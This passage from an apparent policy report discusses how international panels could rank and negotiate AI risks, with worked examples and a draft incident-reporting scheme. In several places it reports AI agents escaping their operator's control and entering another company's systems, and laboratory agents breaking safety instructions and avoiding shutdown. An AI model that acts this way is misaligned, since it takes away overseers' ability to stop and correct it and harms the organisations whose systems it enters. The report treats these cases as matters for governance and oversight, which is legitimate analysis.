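National risk registers handle such outcomes more crudely. For Britain's 2023 National Risk Register, officials scored a reasonable worst case for each risk from 1 to 5 on impact and on likelihood. The top impact score started at just over 1,000 deaths, and the bottom likelihood score covered everything below 0.2%. An accident that killed 2,000 people would therefore get the same impact score as a pandemic that killed 10 million. That may be adequate for planning ambulance services, but an assessment of AI would need more levels at the top of the impact scale and at the bottom of the likelihood scale.

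Sometimes experts have no defensible probability to offer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave none for loss of control in its September brief. It warned instead that stopping OpenAI's escaped agents was no guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. That warning is more informative than a made-up percentage, but governments can't use it to compare loss of control with other risks. Experts could at least give the widest range of probabilities they would defend and say what observations would narrow it.

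### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mainly people who had published machine learning papers, and 111 answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers.

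The respondents' answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth held both views. This is encouraging for a drafter because experts can support work on a risk they think others exaggerate.

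Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Field also had respondents read a short passage about AI, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that better explanations would end the dispute.

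The sample was small, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme, which also funded the study. Field's results are better evidence of how beliefs correlate than of how many experts hold them.

A newer study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), examined arguments instead of survey answers. It used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same subject and looked for the claims on which each pair clashed. They then set aside any clash that would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic one. The table shows what the remaining disagreements were about.

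| Source of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The remaining few per cent concerned definitions. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about whether AI's abilities would arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. By contrast, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted that people should want a relationship with software, though he did not dispute the evidence from Eugenia Kuyda, who develops AI companions, that such companions reduce loneliness.

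So the dispute about extinction may be more open to evidence than people assume, and the dispute about AI companions, a present concern, may be less open to it. But more evidence does not necessarily lead opponents to agree. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views worked together for months and hardly converged.

The study drew on a podcast's guests, who are not a representative sample of experts, and used language models to sort the arguments. It also compared optimists and pessimists about the same risk, so it could not detect a disagreement about whether preventing a possible extinction matters more than helping people whom AI has already hurt. Arguments over mandates are often about that question.

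### A worked ranking

An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on such judgements. Harm A is well documented and causes 10,000 serious injuries a year, or 50,000 in five years. Event B has never happened but would kill 10 million people. Experts put its probability over the same five years between 0.01% and 1%.

The usual way to compare the two harms is to multiply the size of each by its probability. At 0.01%, B has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths (10,000,000 × 0.0001). At 1%, the expected toll is 100,000. If a death and a serious injury count alike, the two harms are equal when B's probability is 50,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.5%. B ranks above A only if its probability is higher than that, and the experts' range extends to both sides of 0.5%.

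Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle whether A or B ranks first, because the order depends on which kind of average is used, even with no new evidence about B. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 1% is 0.505%, which gives 50,500 expected deaths and puts B narrowly first. But when the ends of a range differ a hundredfold, forecasters often prefer the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. That gives 0.1%, or 10,000 expected deaths, and puts A first by five to one.

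Waiting five years and seeing no catastrophe would also do almost nothing to show whether the true probability over that period was 1% or 0.01%. Five years would pass without one 99% of the time in the first case and 99.99% of the time in the second.

Timing can matter as much as probability. Suppose decisions in the next five years create the same chance of B, but the deaths would come in year 30. Economists often give future harms less weight, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in year 30 counts as 1 ÷ 1.03³⁰, or about 0.41 of a death today. B then ranks first only if its probability is above about 1.2%, which is higher than any of the experts' estimates, so A ranks first.

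| Assumption | B ranks first if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries count alike, no discounting | 0.5% |
| One death counts as much as ten serious injuries | 0.05% |
| Only one in five of A's injuries is on record | 2.5% |
| B falls in year 30, discounted at 1% a year | 0.7% |
| B falls in year 30, discounted at 3% a year | 1.2% |
| B kills all 8 billion people instead of 10 million | 0.0006%, or about 1 in 160,000 |

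Researchers could check some of these assumptions, such as how many of A's injuries go unrecorded. For real harms such as AI-enabled fraud, many cases may go unrecorded, so the count may be badly wrong even when the harm is documented.

Other assumptions are moral. It can be reasonable to discount future money because people can invest money now and because it may matter less to a richer society. It is much harder to explain why someone who dies in year 30 loses less than someone who dies this year. Yet the discount rate looks like a technical setting, and an official could choose it without noticing that it determines how the risks are ranked.

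The last row of the table shows the arithmetic behind Huw Price's principle of "big bang, low bar". A catastrophe that would kill everyone outranks A even at a probability too small for any expert to estimate reliably. A panel that ranked risks by expected deaths alone would put extinction first almost regardless of its evidence about other harms.

The calculation leaves out several factors. Hospitals can treat 10,000 injured people spread over a year, but 10 million deaths at once could destroy the health system itself. The victims of the documented harm may mostly belong to a group that other harms have already hit hard. The documented harm might also make the catastrophe more likely, as misinformation could in a pandemic.

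The size of a harm is also a poor guide to where work would do the most good. Suppose the same budget could either prevent a tenth of A's injuries or reduce B's probability by a hundredth of its value. Even if that probability is 1%, the work on B would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, while the work on A would prevent 5,000 injuries. If deaths and injuries count equally, the money is better spent on A even though B is the larger risk.

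### Alternatives to a single ranking

A single ranking can work for similar risks, such as two kinds of fraud for which researchers have comparable figures. For A and B, it would make a disagreement about probabilities and values look like a scientific result. Ministers find a single ranking attractive because it seems to settle which risk comes first. If governments insist on one, the panel should publish the points at which the order changes, as in the table above. Readers could then see that B comes first for anyone who puts its probability above 0.5% and accepts the other assumptions.

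With separate lists, the panel would rank A among documented harms, based on the number of victims and how badly they suffer. It would rank B among possible catastrophes, based on severity and a range of probability. Experts would no longer have to decide how many injuries equal a small chance of 10 million deaths. But the finance ministry would still have one budget, so officials would make that comparison later, perhaps with less thought. Some risks, such as AI that finds software flaws, would appear on both lists.

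Severity tiers group risks by the damage they could do. A possible catastrophe would be in a high tier whether its probability was 0.01% or 1%, so a dispute about its probability could not exclude it from the assessment. However, tiers need an entry requirement, such as a described path to the harm and some evidence for each step, to keep out disasters that are merely imagined.

The panel would also have to decide whether to measure damage per incident or per year. A would be in the lowest tier if the panel measured each incident, because its injuries happen one or a few at a time, but it would rise if the panel used the yearly total. Tiers based on single events understate harms that hurt many people separately, as most of the present harms in this dispute do.

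Governments could also avoid ranking the two kinds of risk by reserving a share of the panel's effort for each. For example, they could set aside 40% of staff time for documented harms and 40% for possible catastrophes, and let the experts assign the remaining 20%. This answers the fear that talk of catastrophe will distract from present harms, and the opposite fear that work on present harms will dilute attention to catastrophe. The percentages would be a political choice, and it is better for governments to make that choice openly than for experts to make it through a discount rate. The shares could remain in place after the reasons for them no longer apply. A review every two or three years would help, and the unassigned 20% would let the panel respond to incidents between reviews.

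For most mandates, the best approach would combine separate lists, a severity tier for each entry, and reserved shares of the panel's time. The panel could still use a single ranking to compare similar risks within a list.

Within each share, experts should spend their time where better evidence could change a decision. For A, they might run a household survey to find unreported injuries. For B, they might test whether safeguards still work when an agent knows about them and tries to evade them. Such tests could narrow the 0.01% to 1% range while B was still hypothetical, which five more years without a disaster would not do.

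## Getting countries to agree on the text

Governments may object to any sentence in a panel's report on AI risks, however the panel weighs those risks. They can approve the wording themselves, advise the experts who write it, or leave it to the experts. Their choice affects how long the report takes, how frank it is, and how easily a government can disown it.

### Three procedures, from scoping to publication

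Governments have the most control in the IPCC. Experts draft an outline of each report at a scoping meeting, and the 195 member governments approve it. Governments also nominate authors and elect the bureau of scientists that chooses among the nominees. The authors write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Outside experts and governments review the drafts, and the authors publish replies to their comments. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received about 78,000 comments.

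Delegates then meet to approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can object to any change that contradicts the long report. Delegates accept the long report as a whole, without negotiating its wording. The 2021 report was published almost four years after its outline was approved.

In return, governments get a text they cannot easily disown. Delegates from oil exporters and low-lying islands all accepted the 2021 summary's statement that human influence on warming was "unequivocal". A minister who later dismissed it would be contradicting their own government's delegation.

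Approval can also make a summary less frank. At a session in Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over an adjective before settling on "discernible" to describe human influence on the climate. The word was cautious, but readers could still tell what the scientists had found. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because some delegates feared the graphs would influence later talks about who should cut emissions. The information stayed in the long report, which few ministers read. Governments approving a summary on AI might, for the same reason, remove figures on how much of the world's computing power is in the United States and China.

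Governments can advise on the Safety Report but cannot overrule its writers. Bengio settles the scope after consultation. Each participating government nominates an adviser to comment on drafts, and the writers decide which comments to accept. An edition takes about a year. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, which was published anyway. The drawback is that a government has not agreed to the text just because its adviser has read a draft.

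Governments had most of their say over the Scientific Panel's work before the experts wrote anything. The General Assembly set the subject and excluded military uses. It also voted on the 40 members, whom the UN had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Each member promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The members met in person for three days and online more than 60 times, and finished their first report about three months after their first meeting, according to the United Nations. Editors from the UN's university helped with the drafting but answered to the members on content.

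The members used that freedom to write that, without independent testing, assurance that frontier AI is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill". They also warned that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". A government with large AI companies would probably have tried to soften the first statement in an approval session, and several governments might have read the second as criticism of themselves.

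| Step | IPCC | Safety Report | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments approve an outline | The chair settles it after consultation | General Assembly resolution |
| Authors | Governments nominate, an elected bureau selects | Independent experts under the chair | The Assembly appoints 40 experts |
| Governments' part in drafting | Formal reviews, with published replies | Nominated advisers comment | None in the text; delegates receive briefings |
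| Final decision on wording | Governments for the summary, authors for the chapters | The writers | The members |
| Time | Almost four years for the 2021 science report | About a year | About three months for the first report |
| Main gain | Governments find it hard to disown | Frank, and no government can block it | Fast and frank, with members from every region |
| Main loss | Speed, and sometimes candour | Governments have accepted nothing | Governments have accepted only the mandate and the members |

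The Scientific Panel's speed left governments little time to form a view of its report. On 19 June, the General Assembly held a session on the Panel's work, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Panel released its report on 1 July, and governments met in Geneva to discuss it on 6 July. Delegates therefore had five days, including a weekend, to read it and get instructions from their capitals. A ministry with its own AI specialists could manage that, but many governments have no such specialists.

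### The General Assembly vote and the Geneva Dialogue

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Recorded support was less broad than the margin suggests, because 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Some of them may have had nobody in the room, so not voting is poor evidence of opposition or support.

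Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Euronews reported that she wanted the UN to concentrate on core missions such as peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She objected to the UN's involvement and where it might lead, not to the inclusion of a particular risk. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still joined the Panel, as they could because members serve in a personal capacity.

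The Assembly can decide by majority, whereas the IPCC approves its summaries by consensus. If the Assembly had needed consensus, the same two objections could have held up the appointments indefinitely.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes it as a forum where all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society could speak on an equal footing after hearing from the Panel. The organisers scheduled it alongside two other UN technology meetings, which saved small delegations a second journey but gave them more meetings to attend at once.

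Governments did not have to accept any of the Panel's findings in Geneva. The search for "common understandings" was left for the second session, in New York in May 2027. Governments can still influence what the experts study. The Panel said it would take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and was ready for new tasks from member states. A government that thinks the first report neglected farm workers or power stations can ask for more on them without renegotiating the report's text.

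### The Security Council's briefing on frontier AI

In September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on a much narrower subject, the security risks of the most capable systems. It had to explain why the Council should be involved. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

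The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with company heads who had told the UN Security Council that they could not be left to prevent disaster by themselves. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

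Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He had also rejected global governance of AI before the Council a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted equal weight for development and security. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing AI's risks meant first ensuring human control, but that each state should decide on its own controls.

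The American statements weaken the case that a narrower mandate would win over the United States. In February, its government opposed a UN panel with a very broad remit. In September, it opposed new global structures at a meeting devoted to severe risks, the subject that supporters of narrow mandates expect to unite rivals. In the same week, it agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. This administration seems to have cared more about the venue than the scope.

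Discussion at the briefing also went beyond its narrow subject, dangerous capabilities, and dealt a good deal with who owns them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the invited experts told the Council. Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thought the greatest danger was powerful AI in too few hands, and he warned against narratives based on fear. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

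### Which risks each government wants on the list

Governments have said more about who should run an assessment than about which risks it should cover, so a drafter has to piece together their views on coverage from speeches, laws and votes.

The United States' position is the hardest to predict, because its officials reject the exercise more often than they discuss its contents. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" and urged governments not to see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". In September, Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. But a year earlier he had promised the Assembly an American-led effort to use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons. An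 American delegation might well accept an entry on engineered pathogens, but it would probably resist one on misinformation, which the administration had wanted removed from its own guidance.

China wants a longer list of risks. Its diplomats warned in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and its authorities updated their classification of AI risks in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). China also treats unequal access to AI as a problem for the UN, and in 2024 it led an Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. Fudan University suggests further subjects for the Panel, including export controls on chips and who is liable when an AI agent causes damage. The university does not speak for the Chinese government, but Chinese officials have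 long complained about American chip controls. An American delegate would probably not agree that these controls are a risk of AI.

EU governments have the least trouble accepting a list that mixes near-term and long-term risks, since their own law covers both fundamental rights and the most severe risks. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and international security that four of them, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, made at the end of 2025. They also worry about dependence on foreign companies. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Assembly in September that countries should be able to audit AI models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He also said France intended to join the race to build frontier models, so its support for a broad assessment may not extend to rules that slow French developers.

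India's IT ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines list malicious use, bias and loss of control among AI's risks, but they also adopt the principle of "innovation over restraint" and say that risk assessment in India should be based on evidence of actual harm. An Indian delegate could therefore accept an entry on loss of control and still ask for documented incidents before agreeing to strong wording.

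Developing countries have no common position, but many of their leaders have raised the concentration of power and wealth as an issue. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Members of the Security Council also raised digital inequality at its September 2025 debate, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. A text that left these subjects out to make agreement easier might lose the support of more governments than it gained.

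Funding also affects countries' sense of ownership. The donors the Panel thanked in its first report were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private foundation. Fudan University warned that such support should bring shared ownership, not only the donors' agendas. There is no sign that these donors influenced the findings, but a government that distrusts the result could easily cite the donor list as a reason.

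In 2026, Russian, American and Chinese leaders or diplomats all spoke of keeping AI, or military decisions that use it, under human control. Russia meant control that each state defines for itself, while Britain and France wanted common standards. Governments can agree on a phrase like "human control" for different reasons, and sometimes without meaning the same thing by it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

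In the 1990s, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. He did this partly to explain how courts work. Judges can agree that a defendant should win while disagreeing about how to interpret the constitution, and they would decide few cases if they had to settle that disagreement first.

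Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI. They gave two conditions for using it. The shared practical problem must be urgent, and the underlying disagreement must be intractable, either because nobody is likely to resolve it soon or because there is too little time to do so. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement of this kind. Its supporters in 1948 included Catholics, liberals and socialists, who had very different ideas about where rights come from.

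Stix and Maas hoped to unite researchers behind common proposals. One of their examples was disinformation, where someone worried about the next election might want the same rules as someone worried about whether society could respond to a future catastrophe. States can use the idea too, but they find it harder to meet the second condition, that AI is urgent enough. Stix and Maas acknowledged that others might deny this, and American officials who put opportunity first come close to doing so.

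Agreements that countries support for different reasons can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far the countries agree. In 1982, for example, some of the countries that voted to suspend commercial whaling wanted a pause until scientists could set safe catch limits, while others thought commercial whaling was wrong. The difference hardly mattered until the early 1990s, when the International Whaling Commission's scientists developed a method for setting limits. Governments that wanted to resume whaling expected the ban to end, but opponents of whaling kept it in place. Iceland left the commission in 1992, though it later rejoined, and Japan left in 2019.

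An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Suppose governments agree that companies must test frontier models before release, but some expect a failed test to stop the release and others expect only that the result will be published. The agreement would work well until a model failed a test, and then the governments would disagree about whether the company could release it.

Stix and Maas also saw these agreements as stopgaps. A quick deal on one policy can end a discussion that would have led everyone to prefer another. If governments settle on incident reports this year, for example, they may not go on to discuss whether some systems should be tested in a sealed network first.

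Of the dangers Stix and Maas described, vagueness matters most to a drafter. People may think they have agreed on a measure when they have agreed only on a broad principle, such as "responsible" development. They then have no measure and have only postponed the argument. Stix and Maas advised keeping such agreements close to concrete policies.

A further problem in applying the idea to a scientific assessment is that governments can't settle a factual question by choosing a midpoint, as they can when negotiating a measure. If some want a deadline of two days and others want eight, for instance, they can agree on five. But if tests show that a safeguard fails half the time, a delegation's wish for a lower number doesn't justify writing "a quarter". Governments can still negotiate which facts to include, how precisely to describe them and how to record doubts about them.

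### One finding, reworded

An invented negotiation shows how far rewording can go. A panel's experts propose this finding:

> Developers have no reliable way to keep highly autonomous AI agents under human control.

It resembles a sentence in the Scientific Panel's July summary. Four delegations object to it, each for its own reasons.

- Country A has several leading AI companies. Its delegates think the sentence condemns every agent already on sale.
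- Country B imports its AI. Its delegates worry less about runaway agents than about hospital software that the hospital can neither inspect nor shut down.
- Country C opposes international oversight. Its delegates say that each state should decide what "human control" means.
- Country D wants companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Its delegates think the sentence blames the technology.

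The experts go back to the evidence and return with a longer text:

> Current methods do not reliably prevent highly autonomous AI agents from breaking their operators' instructions. In laboratory tests, some agents have broken safety instructions and avoided shutdown. In 2026, agents under test at one company entered another company's systems after staff overlooked basic security. Organisations that use agents built elsewhere often cannot inspect them.

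Country A accepts the revised finding because it separates tests from the one real intrusion and no longer seems to condemn every product. The last sentence addresses Country B's concern. Country C can accept the phrase "operators' instructions" because researchers can check those instructions and the phrase leaves open who should write the rules. The mention of what the company's staff failed to do addresses Country D's concern. None of the countries has changed its mind about why the subject matters, and the finding is more informative than it was in the first draft.

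Country A's delegates still doubt the laboratory evidence. The experts ask them for their reasons and print a note beside the finding: "Country A considers these tests too artificial to predict how agents behave in ordinary use." Country C also wants to record its opposition to international inspections. That is a view about policy, so it goes into the minutes instead. Similarly, under the IPCC's rules, if governments cannot reach consensus on a report, scientific differences can appear in the document, while policy differences go into the record of the session.

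Late on the last night, the chair wants a text without any dissent and proposes this:

> Maintaining appropriate human control over advanced AI systems may present challenges in some circumstances.

All four delegations accept the chair's version at once, but it is worthless. A delegate who believed that current methods worked perfectly could sign it, and so could one who expected a catastrophe next year. A simple test of a draft is to ask what evidence would show it to be wrong. No evidence could contradict the chair's version, whereas the experts' longer text would be wrong if agents kept to their instructions through years of determined attempts to make them misbehave.

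| Change in wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Human control" becomes "operators' instructions" | Narrower, but researchers can test it |
| Adding "in laboratory tests" | Tells readers how far the evidence goes |
| "Do not reliably prevent" becomes "may present challenges" | Removes the finding |
| "Highly autonomous AI agents" becomes "advanced AI systems" | Leaves unclear which systems the evidence covers |
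| Adding "in some circumstances" without naming them | Makes the sentence true whatever happens |

Qualifying words can be useful. "In laboratory tests" limits a claim, as "in some circumstances" does, but it also refers to evidence a reader can look up. Length isn't a reliable guide to whether wording is useful, although the useful version here happened to be the longest.

A delegate might go further and propose "AI should remain under human control". This may be a good principle, but an official who reads it learns what governments want, not whether anyone knows how to achieve it.

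If a report records dissent, a government could object to every finding and make a well-supported report look contested. A panel can discourage this by requiring each dissenting government to give its name and cite evidence, and by printing the experts' reply below each objection. Readers can then see when 30 objections came from one government, or when a single objection is serious.

### Negotiating the questions

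Line-by-line approval would be a poor choice for AI. It is slow, and a government opposed to the assessment could use the consensus rule to weaken the findings one by one. But the other two procedures give governments little stake in the result, and governments can easily ignore a report they haven't accepted.

It would be better for governments to negotiate the questions and leave the answers to the experts. All four invented countries could support asking "How reliably can the organisation using an AI agent stop it?", each for its own reasons. The question is concrete enough to avoid the vagueness that Stix and Maas warned about, and no country has to accept an answer in advance. Brazil could ask about market power and the United States about pathogens. Governments would still have to limit the number of questions so that the experts had time to answer them properly.

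Governments could gain some ownership of the report after publication. Each could reply in writing within, say, six months, stating which findings it accepts and which it disputes, with its evidence. Small ministries could reply jointly through a regional organisation. The report would already be in use while governments prepared their replies. Some governments would send nothing, or only praise, and no procedure can make them read the report. But a government that had accepted a finding in writing would find it harder to deny the problem when negotiating what to do about it.

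## Turning the assessment into principles and duties

A government can accept a finding about AI without promising to act on it. It can go further and agree to a principle, such as keeping AI under human control, or to a duty, such as telling other countries within a day about an AI agent that has escaped. States tend to accept fewer duties than principles, because other governments can check whether a state has carried out a duty, whereas principles leave much room for argument about what they require.

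### Assessing widely and binding narrowly

The duties can cover much less than the assessment behind them. One of the Montreal Protocol's expert panels reports on skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage, but the treaty obliges governments only to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. No country could protect the ozone layer alone, and figures on production and trade show whether other countries are keeping their promises.

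Governments made a similar choice about climate change in 1997. The IPCC had assessed a wide range of effects, including those on malaria and coastal cities, but under the Kyoto Protocol governments set binding limits on only six greenhouse gases, and only for industrialised countries. Emissions then grew quickly in large countries without limits, so the duties did not cover much of the problem the experts had described.

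An AI body could likewise report on biased hiring software, voice-cloning fraud and engineered pathogens while states accepted binding duties only on pathogens. A risk suits an international duty if no country can prevent it alone and countries can verify each other's actions. A government can ban biased hiring software whatever its neighbours do, but it may be unable to keep out a pandemic started abroad with a foreign model. Fraud falls in between, because a government can regulate its own banks but needs foreign police to catch criminals abroad.

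Some campaigners already combine a long list of risks with a short list of prohibitions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a statement with more than 300 prominent signatories, covers mass unemployment and disinformation as well as engineered pandemics. But in a press release, the campaign asked governments to prohibit only specific uses and behaviours that are too dangerous to allow anywhere, and to enforce the bans. The signatories wanted agreement by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, and governments look certain to miss that deadline.

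Critics of the Bletchley agenda could fairly complain that such an arrangement would cover catastrophic risks in a treaty but discrimination only in a chapter of the assessment. National laws already cover much fraud and discrimination, but they do little to protect people whose regulator cannot examine a foreign model. Even a short list of duties could help those people if it required richer states to pay for testing and legal expertise in other countries.

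Governments may also fear that a broad assessment will commit them to duties they never accepted. Drafters could write into the mandate that findings create no obligations and that any new duty needs a separate agreement. Governments would then have less reason to keep a risk out of the assessment, although courts could still rely on the findings. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on IPCC findings when it upheld an order for the government to cut emissions faster.

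### Measures that reduce both kinds of risk

Some measures should help with both present harms and catastrophes, so governments can support them without first agreeing which matters more. Proposals most often include incident reporting, independent testing, human oversight and societal resilience.

In independent testing, someone other than the developer examines a model. Testers with enough access can look for dangerous knowledge of pathogens and for unequal treatment of loan applicants. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the Scientific Panel published a brief in November 2026 on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages to find where it is unsafe. Testing is less effective against fraud, since a criminal can use an old voice-cloning tool that no institute has examined. Good results also don't guarantee safety. Scholefield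 and colleagues note that small changes to a test's prompts can change a model's score considerably, and that Britain's institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

People use "human oversight" for two different safeguards. A loan officer who can overturn a program's refusal protects one applicant, while an engineer who can shut down an agent may protect millions of people. Both safeguards fail if the person has no time to think. According to allAfrica, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a "kill switch" to be a condition of sale, so that governments could cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency. A small state could then stop using a model that had begun to misbehave inside its banks. But the switch would not stop an agent that attacked those banks from abroad, and using it would also cut off a hospital that depended on the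 model.

Societal resilience is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call it the most neglected defence against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). For example, a bank can phone a customer on a known number before making a large transfer, a hospital can keep paper records and a generator, and a health ministry can stockpile protective equipment. These precautions work whether a criminal, a runaway agent or an ordinary fault caused the trouble, so governments can take them without settling how dangerous AI is.

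However, resilience does little for someone whom a biased program has rejected, and nobody can recover from extinction. Resilience is also hard to make an international duty, because inspectors can count generators but cannot easily measure how well a society would cope.

### Incident reporting for a deepfake fraud and an escaped agent

Incident reporting has support from companies as well as governments. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue called for better disclosure of incidents when they briefed the Security Council in September. Scholefield and colleagues would require companies to report harm caused by AI and would enable citizens to report it too. Their reason is partly political, since people may act only after they see concrete harm, and a public record of incidents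 could build support for a treaty. But if the record is full of scams, voters might demand better protection from scams instead of a treaty.

A single set of reporting rules would suit some incidents badly. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million to criminals. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 was a very different event, with no fraudster behind it. One workable set of rules for the two kinds of incident might look like this:

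| Step | Deepfake fraud | Agent outside its operator's control |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Someone uses AI-generated media to deceive a person for money | An AI system breaks out of the limits its operator set |
| Threshold | Count all known cases; report a single case abroad only if it is very large or uses a new method | Report every case, including near misses |
| Recipient | Police and banks, which send totals to a national statistics office | A national AI authority, which alerts its counterparts |
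| Deadline | At once to the bank; yearly for international totals | First alert within 24 hours; fuller report within two weeks |
| Follow-up | Recover the money, prosecute, warn the public about the method | Stop the agent, preserve its records, investigate independently, warn other developers |

The definitions differ because fraud requires a victim, whereas the most informative escape by an agent may be one that hurt nobody. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in November for more transparency about near misses as well as serious incidents. Reporting near misses makes sense for agents, but for fraud it would include every scam call on which someone hung up, and no office could read all the reports.

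Public health officials already use two thresholds in this way. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a single case of smallpox, but it reports seasonal flu through routine counts. For less obvious events, officials answer four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours. AI officials could use a similar test for a case that fits neither column, such as an agent that commits fraud without instructions.

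Whoever learns of an incident first should have to report it. The company whose model produced a deepfake used for fraud may never hear of the crime, so the duty has to fall on banks and police. If an agent escapes, its developer may at first be the only one who knows, and it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The rules would need penalties for concealment, protection for employees who speak up, and a way for victims such as Hugging Face to report directly. The first alert should be confidential, because details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

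Speed matters more for the agent because it may still be running. Europe's code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which is a long time if the agent is moving through other companies' systems. A report after 24 hours will contain mistakes, so regulators should let companies correct it without penalty.

A harder question about follow-up is whether a report should count against the company that makes it. Aviation investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts, and pilots report more mistakes when they don't expect punishment. But Tucker and colleagues saw the OpenAI incident as corporate misconduct, and victims need evidence to claim damages. A fair compromise would protect prompt reports of near misses and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. This compromise is unnecessary for fraud, because the people who commit it won't file reports.

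### A framework convention or a treaty on the largest models

Governments could agree on incident reporting alone, but most treaty proposals go further. In a framework convention, states first agree on goals, principles and a way of making decisions, then negotiate detailed duties in separate agreements called protocols. The UN's 1992 climate convention is the best-known example. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues proposed one for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research organisation.

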